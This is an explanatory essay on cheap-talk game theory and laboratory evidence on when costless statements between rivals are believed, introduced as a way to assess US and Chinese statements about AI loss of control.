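# Cheap Talk Between Rivals: When Costless Statements Change Behaviour, and What US and Chinese Statements on AI Loss of Control Convey

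## What cheap talk is and why it is sometimes believed

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender and makes a claim the receiver cannot verify. Economists began to model it in the early 1980s, when Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied an expert advising a decision-maker. Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) applied the idea to rival firms that each want to enter a market with room for only one. Political scientists have since extended it to diplomacy, where much of what governments tell each other fits the definition.

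It is hard to see why a rival should act on a statement that honest and dishonest speakers can make equally easily. For example, a government that plans to attack its neighbour can deny it in the same words as a government with no such plan, and neither gives up anything by doing so.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think the puzzle rests partly on a confusion about the word "cheap". Talk is cheap because the words themselves don't change anyone's payoff, but listeners' responses to them do. A listener who believes a lie will make a mistake. Sometimes that mistake would hurt the liar too, which gives even a perfectly ruthless speaker a reason to tell the truth. The question to ask about any costless statement is therefore what the speaker would gain or lose if the listener got it wrong.

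### Talk, signals, proof and commitment

A used-car seller's claim that the car runs well is cheap talk, because the owner of a bad car can say the same thing.

The seller can also offer a warranty. *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) uses warranties as its standard case of a costly signal, an action that is informative because a sender of another type would not find it worth the cost. To use invented numbers, suppose buyers pay $1,000 more for a car they believe is sound, and each month of warranty costs the owner of a sound car $50 in repairs and the owner of a bad one $400. A two-month warranty proves little, because the owner of the bad car would spend $800 to gain $1,000. A three-month warranty would cost that owner $1,200 but the owner of the sound car only $150, so only the owner of the sound car would offer one. The warranty separates the two owners because it costs them different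 amounts, and a signal that cost both the same would not do so, however expensive it was.

Verifiable disclosure also differs from cheap talk because the messages a sender can choose from depend on the truth, whereas under cheap talk every sender can choose any message (Sobel 2007, *Cheap Talk*). For example, a company selling shares may show investors an audited financial statement (Milgrom 2008, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*). The statement may cost the company little, but a company with bad accounts cannot honestly obtain a good one.

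A binding commitment changes the speaker's later options or incentives. A builder who signs a contract with a heavy penalty for finishing late has a strong incentive to finish on time, so the client can rely on the date without knowing anything about his character. In cheap talk, the sender cannot commit to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver cannot commit to a rule for how it will respond (Wolitzky, 2024, *Cheap Talk*).

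### Types and equilibria

Farrell and Rabin use a job interview to explain how cheap talk works. An employer, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to put an applicant, Sally, in the job that suits her. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco initially thinks the two are equally likely. Sally's ability is her *type*, the general term for what a player privately knows about itself, such as a preference, an intention or a belief about some risk. Each cell below gives Sally's payoff first and Rayco's second.

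| Sally's type | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Sally states her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. A high-ability Sally gets 2 and a low-ability Sally gets 1, and either would get 0 if she lied. Rayco does best by acting on what she says. This is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing its own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. The beliefs fit if, after any message that some type sends, the receiver updates its starting belief using the sender's strategy and Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

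In this equilibrium the types *separate*, meaning they send different messages and so reveal which type they are. When they send the same message they *pool*, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

Suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring the work, so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job instead of 0. If Rayco believed claims of high ability, both types would make them, so the claim tells Rayco nothing and it still considers the two types equally likely. The undemanding job then gives Rayco an expected payoff of 1.5 (half of 3) and the demanding job only 0.5, so every applicant gets the undemanding job, including a high-ability Sally who is telling the truth. To show her ability, she needs a costly signal, such as a qualification that a less able applicant would find too hard to be worth earning.

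### Why babbling never goes away

Even the friendly version of the interview has a second equilibrium. If Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, her statements can't affect her job, so she may as well say things unrelated to her ability. Rayco is then right to ignore her, and neither has a reason to change. Theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and are ignored. Every cheap-talk game has one, because the argument doesn't depend on the numbers in the table.

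Babbling can leave both players worse off. In the first table, it cuts Rayco's expected payoff from 2 to 1.5 and Sally's, averaged over her two types, from 1.5 to 0.5. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because Sally gains nothing by telling the truth if Rayco ignores her, and Rayco has no reason to listen if her statements carry no information.

Game theorists usually deal with an implausible equilibrium by asking what a receiver should infer from an unexpected message. This often works in signalling games, because some types could not profit from sending a costly message and the receiver can rule them out. Kreps and Sobel explain that the method fails for cheap talk because sending any message costs every type nothing. The receiver therefore cannot use cost to rule out any type, and can always treat a surprising message like the ones it already ignores.

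Farrell and Rabin still find babbling absurd in the friendly interview, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of "my ability is high" and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell tried to turn this into a rule, under which a receiver believes a new statement if the types of sender it describes, and no others, would gain from being believed. Kreps and Sobel report that in some games, including certain versions of Crawford and Sobel's, no equilibrium survives this rule. Other theorists add a few senders who always tell the truth and receivers who always believe them, or a small cost of lying. These additions can favour informative equilibria under further assumptions, but they change the model, because some players no longer act strategically or talk is no longer entirely costless.

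The theory can therefore prove that talk conveys nothing in some games, but in others it can show only that talk might convey something, not that it must. We need experiments and historical records to find out whether real speakers and listeners settle on the informative equilibrium.

### Two games between rivals

Sally was describing a fact about herself, but rivals more often talk about what they will do. Two small games have shaped most of the discussion of such statements.

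The *prisoners' dilemma* is a game in which each player does better by defecting, no matter what the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto choose how hard to work on a joint project. High effort is cooperation, low effort is defection, and Susan's payoff is listed first.

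| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Susan works hard, Roberto gets 7 by working hard and 8 by slacking. If she slacks, he gets 5 by working hard and 6 by slacking. Slacking therefore gets him one more point however likely he thinks she is to work hard. If Susan promises high effort, Roberto will still slack even if he believes her completely, so her sincerity doesn't affect his choice.

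This holds for a single round between players who care only about the payoffs shown. If the same two people play repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does, and joint cooperation can become an equilibrium that talking might help them reach. Farrell and Rabin also note that experimental subjects often behave as if mutual cooperation were worth something extra to them, in which case their actual payoffs differ from those shown.

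In a *stag hunt*, each player wants to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch rabbits alone. Artemis's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. Calliope's choice now depends on what she expects Artemis to do. If she thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag gives her 9*p* on average, and hunting rabbits gives her 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which is 7 + *p*. Stag is better only when *p* is above 7/8. If *p* starts at one half, she will hunt rabbits, although she would much rather they both hunted stag. A few words from Artemis could change her mind if they raised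 *p* above 7/8.

Theorists disagree about whether they should. Even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 instead of 7 when Calliope hunts stag, so she wants Calliope to believe her promise either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should therefore disregard it. Farrell and Rabin see the force of this argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Standard theory thus gives talk no role in the one-shot prisoners' dilemma and a contested role in the stag hunt. Whether talk can help two rivals depends heavily on which game they are in, or believe they are in.

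### Three conditions

These cases suggest three conditions for a costless statement to convey something that changes what a rival does:

1. The receiver's best action depends on what it learns.
2. Different types of sender want different responses.
3. The sender's interests are close enough to the receiver's that it does not gain by misreporting.

Sobel gives versions of the second and third conditions as necessary for meaningful cheap talk. Talk cannot affect behaviour without the first condition, which fails in the prisoners' dilemma. The second fails in the interview for the better-paid job, because Sally wants that job whatever her ability.

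A case can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. Farrell and Rabin imagine able applicants who want the undemanding job so they can idle, and less able applicants who want the demanding job for its salary. The two groups want different jobs, but each wants the one that Rayco, the employer, would refuse them if it knew the truth. If Rayco believed them, it would put every applicant in the wrong job.

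The second condition has an exception. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but does not care which good the buyer takes. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, so the buyer can believe the seller's statement, and in Wolitzky's example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But the seller is truthful out of indifference, and Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria survive once the seller has even slight preferences.

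Sobel remarks that the need for common interest "naively" rules out communication with enemies. Talk can achieve nothing in a strictly zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but few rival states are in that position, if only because a war would usually harm both.

*Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models a dispute in which one state makes demands, a second decides what to concede, and the first then chooses between peace and war. If only one issue is in dispute, the first state's statements convey nothing, because it wants the second to back down whether or not it is bluffing. When there are two issues, the first state can convey information by saying that it will fight over one and not the other.

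In Trager's numerical example, a state that cares about only one of the two issues does better to admit it. If it does, its rival concedes that issue and keeps the other, which gives the state a payoff of 45. If it claims to care about both, it has a 64 per cent chance of winning both, for a payoff of 50, and a 36 per cent chance of winning neither and going to war, for a payoff of 20. Exaggerating therefore yields an average payoff of 39.2. Admitting weakness on one issue also makes the state's threat over the other believable. The rival had put the chance of a fight over that issue at 60 per cent, and now knows that the threat is real.

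None of this removes the babbling equilibrium. Where the three conditions hold, a statement can be informative, and the listener may still ignore it.

The US and Chinese governments have both made statements about loss of control over AI, meaning that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Could either government learn anything new about the other from those statements that would give it a reason to act differently? Or would a government with no intention of holding back have said the same?

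## How much can be conveyed when interests partly align

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how close a sender's interests must be to the receiver's for talk to be informative, and how much information it can convey when those interests are close but not identical. Most later work on cheap talk extends their model.

In the model, the sender knows a number that the receiver needs. The receiver hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) use the example of a manager who knows how good a firm's prospects are and shareholders who decide how much to invest. The shareholders want investment to match the prospects. The manager enjoys running a large firm and always wants somewhat more investment than that.

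### A manager who always wants a little more

The firm's prospects, *t*, lie on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If the shareholders invest *a*, their payoff is −(*a* − *t*)² and the manager's is −(*a* − *t* − *b*)². The shareholders' ideal investment is therefore *t*, and the manager's is *t* + *b*. The gap *b* is the manager's *bias*, and everyone knows its size.

Suppose first that the manager reports the exact truth and the shareholders believe her. Let *b* be 0.05 and *t* be 0.50. An honest report gets her 0.50, but she wants 0.55, so she will say 0.55. If the shareholders learn to subtract 0.05 from her reports, she will say 0.60. Whatever correction they apply, she gains by adding a little more, so exact reporting can't be an equilibrium.

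Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the scale divides into intervals and the manager reveals only which interval contains *t*. When the shareholders learn that *t* lies between *w* and *x*, they invest the midpoint, (*w* + *x*)/2, which is their best guess when all values are equally likely.

The cutoffs between intervals have to sit where the manager has no reason to cheat. Take three neighbouring cutoffs, *w* < *x* < *y*, and a manager whose prospects are exactly *x*. She must be indifferent between reporting the lower interval and reporting the upper one. If she strictly preferred the upper one, a manager just below *x* would claim it too, and the cutoff would not hold. Since she wants *x* + *b* and dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally, she is indifferent when *x* + *b* lies halfway between the two investments on offer:

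*x* + *b* = ½ [(*w* + *x*)/2 + (*x* + *y*)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*y* − *x* = (*x* − *w*) + 4*b*

So each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.

This limits how many intervals can fit. If the lowest has length *L* and there are *N* of them, their lengths are *L*, *L* + 4*b*, *L* + 8*b* and so on, and they must add up to 1:

*NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

*L* has to be positive, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. The bias must therefore be below 1/4 for two intervals, below 1/12 for three, and below 1/24 for four. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, with a single interval covering the whole scale.

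With a bias of 1/20, three intervals fit (2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6) and four do not (2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 = 1.2). The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and each of the others is 4*b* = 1/5 longer than the one below it.

| The manager's report | Prospects | Length | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Fair | 2/15 to 7/15 | 5/15 | 3/10 |
| Good | 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 |

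To check the upper cutoff, take a manager whose prospects are exactly 7/15. She would like investment of 7/15 + 1/20, which is 31/60. Saying "fair" gets her investment of 18/60, and saying "good" gets her 44/60. Both amounts are 13/60 away from what she wants, so she is indifferent, and a manager with slightly worse prospects prefers to say "fair".

The manager's honesty here depends on her having only broad terms to choose from. She would like to exaggerate slightly, but she can only jump from "fair" to "good", which would bring far more investment than she wants. A more precise vocabulary would let her exaggerate slightly, and the shareholders would stop believing her. High reports have to be vaguer than low ones because she is tempted to overstate her prospects. The wider the range of prospects "good" covers, the more unwanted investment a manager with fair prospects would attract by using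 it.

A small bias causes a modest loss of information, but as the bias grows, all information is lost well before the two sides' interests become opposed. The last column below shows how much the shareholders' average squared error falls in the most informative equilibrium, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 81% |
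| 1/8 | 2 | 56% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0% |

At a bias of 1/4, the manager and the shareholders still agree that better prospects call for more investment, but they can't communicate because that agreement is too weak to outweigh her wish to exaggerate.

The manager is also worse off. At a bias of 1/20, her average loss in the three-interval equilibrium is about 0.018. If she could commit in advance to reporting the exact truth, her loss would be 0.0025, because investment would always be 1/20 below what she wanted. She would prefer to make that commitment, but cheap talk by definition gives her no way to do so.

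### Which equilibrium, and in what words

Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist. At a bias of 1/20, one has two intervals, divided at 2/5. There is always a babbling equilibrium too. Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state.

Farrell's rule for believing new statements rejects all of these equilibria, so it can't be used to choose among them. A survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, describes a later test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that can. This test rules out any equilibrium in which the lowest type of sender would rather prove its type. A manager with the worst possible prospects wants investment of 0.05. She gets 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two intervals, so in both cases she would rather prove her type and get 0. With three intervals she gets about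 0.07, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so that equilibrium passes the test.

This analysis does not determine which words the manager uses. Blume and colleagues point out that every sender in the top interval might claim the maximum. In the example, any manager with prospects above 7/15 would then call them perfect, and nearly all of them would be lying. The shareholders would still invest 11/15, because they know which managers make that claim. A superlative can therefore be informative even when it is almost always false, as long as listeners know which senders use it.

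### More than one issue

Adding a second issue can make talk informative even when a sender wants the highest possible response on both. In Trager's model of a two-issue dispute, discussed earlier, a state that cares about only one issue does better by admitting this than by bluffing over both.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, show that comparisons can be credible even when the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth. Suppose an official wants as much money as possible for two programmes and doesn't care how it is split. The treasury wants to give each programme what it needs, and the needs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The treasury will disregard any claim that both needs are great, but the official can credibly say which is greater. The treasury then expects the larger need to be 2/3 and the smaller 1/3, and pays those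 amounts. The total is 1 whichever programme the official names, so the official gains nothing by lying. The treasury's average squared error on each programme falls from 1/12 to 1/18.

If the official cares twice as much about the first programme, a simple ranking no longer works, because the official always does better by naming the first. The treasury can still get an honest answer by asking whether the first need is more than twice the second. After a "yes" it expects a first need of 2/3 and a second of 1/6, and after a "no" it expects 4/9 and 11/18. With the first programme counted double, either answer is worth 3/2 to the official. The treasury has to know how the official weighs the two programmes to find a question whose answers are worth the same to the official. If it is wrong about the weights, it will hear the same answer every time.

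Such an official, like Wolitzky's seller with two goods, tells the truth only out of indifference, so a slight preference unknown to the listener could end truthful communication. The state in Trager's example has a stronger reason to tell the truth, since exaggerating would leave it strictly worse off.

Comparisons help the listener but not necessarily the speaker. The official, for example, gets a total of 1 with or without talking. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) works out how much a sender of this kind can gain. Suppose the receiver were honestly given some information about the state. If even the worst outcome for the sender that could follow is better than the outcome of silence, some cheap-talk equilibrium gives the sender as much as that worst outcome. The sender can't get more by counting on the better outcomes, because if one message led to a better result than another,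 every type of sender would send it.

A receiver can learn far more from two senders than from one. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that with several issues and more than one sender, the receiver can usually learn everything, however large the conflicts of interest. Suppose a minister with two advisers must set a budget and a deadline. One adviser always wants a bigger budget but shares the minister's view of the deadline. The other always wants a later deadline but shares the minister's view of the budget. The minister can learn about both by asking each adviser about the issue on which that adviser has no bias. If an adviser is biased on both issues, say towards a bigger budget and a later deadline, there is still some combination of the two on which that adviser and the minister agree. The method fails if both advisers are biased in the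 same direction, because they then agree with the minister on the same combination and neither can be trusted on the rest.

In laboratory experiments, people seem able to use an obvious area of agreement but are poor at finding a hidden one. Lai, Lim and Wang gave two senders information about a state with a horizontal and a vertical part, and a receiver had to choose among four actions. Receivers generally identified the state more often with two senders than with one. They did much better when each sender could talk only about the part on which it agreed with the receiver, a restriction that makes no difference in Battaglini's theory. Blume and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vespa and Wilson in which full revelation largely occurred when the shared interest lay along one of the original axes. When subjects had to work out a combination of the two axes, full revelation disappeared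 and senders exaggerated in the direction they favoured.

### Longer conversations

The manager above speaks once, to shareholders who know nothing that she doesn't. Aumann and Hart (2003) showed in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when, as here, only one side has information to share.

Krishna and Morgan found a way to do this in Crawford and Sobel's model with two rounds of talk. With a bias of 1/10, a single message allows at most two intervals, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. With two rounds, the manager first says whether prospects are below 0.2. At the same moment, she and the shareholders each name a whole number from 1 to 9. If the sum of their numbers leaves a remainder from 0 to 4 when divided by 9, which happens five times in nine, the conversation may continue. Neither side can change these odds as long as the other picks at random.

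If the manager said "below 0.2", the shareholders invest 0.1. If she said "above" and the conversation continues, she also reports whether prospects are above 0.4, and they invest 0.7 if she says they are and 0.3 if she says they aren't. If the conversation stops there, they invest 0.6.

A manager whose prospects are exactly 0.2 wants an investment of 0.3. If she says "below", she gets 0.1, for a loss of 0.04. If she says "above", she gets the 0.3 she wants five times in nine, but four times in nine the talks break down and she gets 0.6, for a loss of 0.09. Her average loss is 0.04 either way. The risk of ending up with far too much investment keeps a manager with poor prospects from claiming better ones. Babbling is useful here because that threat is credible only because the shareholders are right to ignore anything said after the talks end.

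The improvement is small, with the shareholders' average squared error falling from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Blume and colleagues report that for biases below 1/8, a protocol of this kind does as well as any form of communication can, including communication through a trusted mediator.

Unreliable communication can also help, for a related reason. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the sender is equally likely to be either of two types. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

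| Sender's type | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Type 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Type 1 wants the receiver to know its type. If its messages were reliable and the receiver believed them, type 2 would reveal itself by staying silent and get a payoff of −1. Type 2 would therefore imitate type 1 to get 1 instead. The receiver could then no longer use the messages to tell the types apart, and would always take action 3.

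Now suppose that the only means of communication is a pigeon that gets lost half the time, an idea Blume and colleagues take from Roger Myerson. Type 1 sends it and type 2 does not. When no pigeon arrives, the receiver puts the chance of type 2 at only 2/3, because type 1's pigeon may have got lost, and action 3 is still a best reply. Type 2 now does better by staying silent, which gets it 2, than by sending a pigeon, which would get it 1.5 on average. Type 1 averages 2.5, and the receiver's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.25.

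### Two listeners

Governments rarely speak to one audience at a time. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked how a second listener changes what a sender can credibly tell the first. In their model, each listener picks one of two actions and wants that action to match the true state. The sender cares about the sum of what it gets from the two responses.

Suppose a firm knows whether its market is large or small. It wants its bank to know the truth, because a loan of the wrong size would hurt the firm. But it always wants a potential competitor to think the market is small and stay out. The invented numbers below show what the firm gains or loses when each listener believes the truth instead of the opposite.

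| | Market is large | Market is small |
|---|---|---|
| Bank believes the truth | +3 | +3 |
| Competitor believes the truth | −1 | +1 |
| Both believe it | +2 | +4 |

In private, the firm can talk credibly to its bank but not to its competitor, because it would tell the competitor that the market is small whatever its true size. In a public statement it has to tell them both the same thing. If the market is large, lying would gain the firm 1 by keeping the competitor out but lose it 3 by spoiling the loan. The firm therefore tells the truth, and the competitor can believe a public statement that it would be right to ignore in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *one-sided discipline*.

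Suppose instead that the competitor's entry would cost the firm 5. If the firm publicly told the truth about a large market, it would now get 3 − 5 = −2, so it would lie, and nobody can believe its public statements. The bank loses information that the firm would willingly have shared in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion*, and they suspected that it would occur in treaty negotiations if every statement were public.

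In *mutual discipline*, neither listener can believe what the sender says in private, but both can believe what it says to them together. Suppose a firm wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. It would mislead either one in private. In public, any lie that pleases one annoys the other, so if the two incentives roughly balance, the firm has no reason to lie.

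Crawford and Sobel's model shows how strong this effect can be. Goltsman and Pavlov, whose work Blume and colleagues summarise, gave the sender two receivers with different biases. Suppose one wants an action 0.3 above the sender's ideal and the other wants one 0.3 below it. Each gap is over 1/4, so the sender can convey nothing to either receiver in private. In public, overstating the state would bring the second receiver's action closer to the sender's ideal but push the first's further away. Because the sender's losses grow with the square of the distance, the harm outweighs the gain for a lie of any size, so the sender can reveal the state precisely. How much the sender can convey in public depends on the average of the two biases, which here is zero.

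Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions in the laboratory. As Blume and colleagues recount, subjects played 18 rounds in pairs and 20 rounds in groups of one sender and two receivers, under several sets of payoffs. Adding a second receiver changed behaviour in the predicted direction for one-sided discipline, mutual discipline and subversion, although senders were more truthful and receivers more trusting than they would be in equilibrium.

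### What people do in the laboratory

That excess of honesty and trust appears in almost every experiment of this kind. Researchers have had to rely on experiments because they can rarely observe the sender's private information or the size of its bias outside the laboratory.

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test. Four senders and four receivers met in changing pairs over twelve rounds. The state was a number from 1 to 4, and a sender could name a single number or a range. As preferences diverged, messages became less informative and actions matched the state less often, though the difference in actions was clear only between treatments with widely different biases. The design made it hard to tell which equilibrium people were playing, because a receiver who has learned nothing is indifferent between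 choosing 2 and 3 and so can appear to believe a message they are ignoring.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, removed that ambiguity. Their subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, never played with the same partner twice. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The receiver chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the state. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the state by a known bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4.

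At a bias of 0.5, the sender can be fully honest in equilibrium because the states are 2 apart, so even the smallest lie would overshoot the result the sender wants. Full honesty is impossible on Crawford and Sobel's continuous scale. At biases of 1.2 and 2, the sender can convey only partial information, and at 4 none. The table gives the correlations predicted by the most informative equilibrium, followed by those Cai and Wang found.

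| Bias | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

Every measured correlation fell as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies. At biases of 1.2 and above, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on messages more, than the equilibrium predicts. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*. It didn't always lead to better-informed decisions. At biases of 1.2 and 2, receivers' actions tracked the state slightly less well than in equilibrium, because honest senders were often paired with suspicious receivers, and liars with trusting ones.

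At the largest bias, the receivers' trust cost them money. They averaged 65.8 points, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. The messages were still informative. When a receiver heard "5", for example, the true state averaged 3.25. A receiver who discounted messages correctly would have earned more than one who ignored them, but on average the subjects discounted too little. Cai and Wang found no sign that people learned to do better over 31 rounds.

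Lafky, Lai and Lim divide the explanations for overcommunication into those based on preferences the payoffs leave out, such as a dislike of lying, and those based on people reasoning only a few steps ahead. Cai and Wang favoured the second kind. Some of their senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Other senders inflated their reports by exactly the bias, as if every receiver would believe them, and other receivers subtracted exactly the bias, as if every sender had added it. About three-quarters of the subjects fitted one of the types in this sequence.

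A government might reason more carefully than a student with a few minutes to decide, which would reduce any overcommunication caused by shallow reasoning. Overcommunication caused by honesty would depend on who was speaking. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Wood, who estimated that both causes contributed but that limited reasoning contributed more. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, is consistent with this. People overcommunicated again, but they behaved more as theory predicts when the game had three states instead of five. A simpler game leaves less room for mistakes in reasoning but should do little to change how people feel about lying.

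Most of these experiments let subjects send only numbers or stock phrases, which might itself encourage them to exaggerate. A 2025 experiment, *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, tested this by letting some senders write freely. Those senders still exaggerated and still revealed more than equilibrium allows. Free text made the outcomes more efficient, with senders gaining more than receivers.

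Letting people be vague can make them more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a game by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which a leader learns whether a joint project's value is low, intermediate or high and then sends a message to a follower. When only precise messages were available, leaders often lied about an intermediate value and called it high. When they could also be vague, they used vague messages for intermediate values and reported low and high values truthfully. Followers could have inferred from a vague message that the value was intermediate, but they did not, and leaders continued to be vague.

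## When a promise to cooperate helps players coordinate

Crawford and Sobel's manager reports a fact that her words can't affect. But a player who promises to cooperate can still change her mind, and whether she wants to keep her promise may depend on whether the listener believed it.

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. Their town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and at most 0 if they eat apart. Susan tells Roberto that she is going to one of the good restaurants. She wants him to believe this if it is true, but not if she is going somewhere else, because he would go to the wrong place. Her statement is therefore *self-signalling*, meaning that she wants him to believe it only if she means to carry it out. It is also *self-committing*,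 because if he believes it, she wants to carry it out.

Farrell argued that people who share a language will believe a statement like Susan's, so the speaker can choose the equilibrium. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes Farrell's 1988 model of this. One player suggests what everyone should do, and the others believe the suggestion if each would want to follow it when expecting the rest to do the same. In this model, players who all want the same outcome are certain to reach the best equilibrium.

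Talk achieves less when the players prefer different equilibria. Suppose two firms need to adopt the same technical standard. Each gets 3 if both adopt its own standard, 1 if both adopt the other firm's, and nothing if they choose differently. If nothing distinguishes the firms, each chooses its own standard 3/4 of the time in equilibrium. They match 3/8 of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 0.75.

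In 1987, Farrell studied games like this in which both sides first announce their plans at the same moment. If one firm says it will insist on its own standard and the other says it will give way, they do as they said. If both announce the same thing, they go back to guessing. Each firm hopes the other will give way, so each announces nine times in ten that it will insist, and a round of talk raises the average payoff only to 0.975. Further rounds bring the average closer to 1, but never above the 1 that a firm gets by adopting its rival's standard.

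Crawford reports similar results from a 1989 experiment. Without messages, players coordinated less than half the time. When only one player could announce a plan, they coordinated 95 per cent of the time, almost always on the outcome that player preferred. When both announced at once, they coordinated 55 per cent of the time, and several rounds of announcements raised this only to 63 per cent.

### Aumann's objection

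In the stag hunt, both players prefer the same equilibrium, but a promise to play it raises a different problem. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. The table shows her payoffs if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, and if Calliope ignores her and hunts rabbits.

| What Artemis plans to hunt | Calliope believes her | Calliope ignores her |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Rabbits | 8 | 7 |

The promise is self-committing because, if Calliope believes it, Artemis gets 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. But it isn't self-signalling, because Artemis gains from being believed whichever animal she plans to hunt. That is why Aumann (1990) thought such a promise uninformative.

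Artemis prefers to hunt rabbits only if she puts the chance of Calliope hunting stag below 7/8. If she were confident that Calliope would believe her promise to hunt stag, she would do better to keep it. She makes the promise even when she plans to hunt rabbits, because it can't lower her payoff and might get her 8 instead of 7. So the liar in Aumann's argument is someone who doubts that her promise will work. Hunters have good reason to keep such promises if they trust them, and to break them if they don't. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, points out that trusting and distrusting these promises are both internally consistent views.

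Farrell found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses her action before her message, but thought it unclear whether the criticism holds if she speaks before deciding how to act.

The same difficulty arises when a firm proposes to a competitor that both cut output to raise prices. The firm would like its competitor to cut output even if the firm itself plans to cheat. Farrell and Rabin note that such talk is still suspect under antitrust law, and that experiments generally support this suspicion. They add that the proposal becomes self-signalling if retaliation would leave a cheating firm worse off than if the two firms had never tried to collude.

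### Three stag hunts in the laboratory

Small changes in the payoffs can remove Aumann's objection. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared three stag hunts in which cooperating paid a player 1,000 points if the other player also cooperated and nothing otherwise.

| Version | Both defect | Defect alone | What a player who plans to defect wants |
|---|---|---|---|
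| Neutral | 800 | 800 | Doesn't care what the other does |
| Aumann's | 700 | 900 | The other to cooperate |
| Self-signalling | 900 | 700 | The other to defect |

In the self-signalling version, a player who promises to cooperate but intends to defect loses 200 points if the other player believes the promise, so only a player who intends to cooperate has a reason to make it.

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) had already tested the neutral version. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players cooperated in 0 per cent of games without messages, 53 per cent of games where one player could announce an intention, and 90 per cent of games where both could.

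Clark and colleagues had 160 people at the University of Manchester play either the neutral version or Aumann's for ten rounds, with a new partner each time. In half the sessions, both players first announced their intentions simultaneously by computer.

| | Neutral version | Aumann's version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
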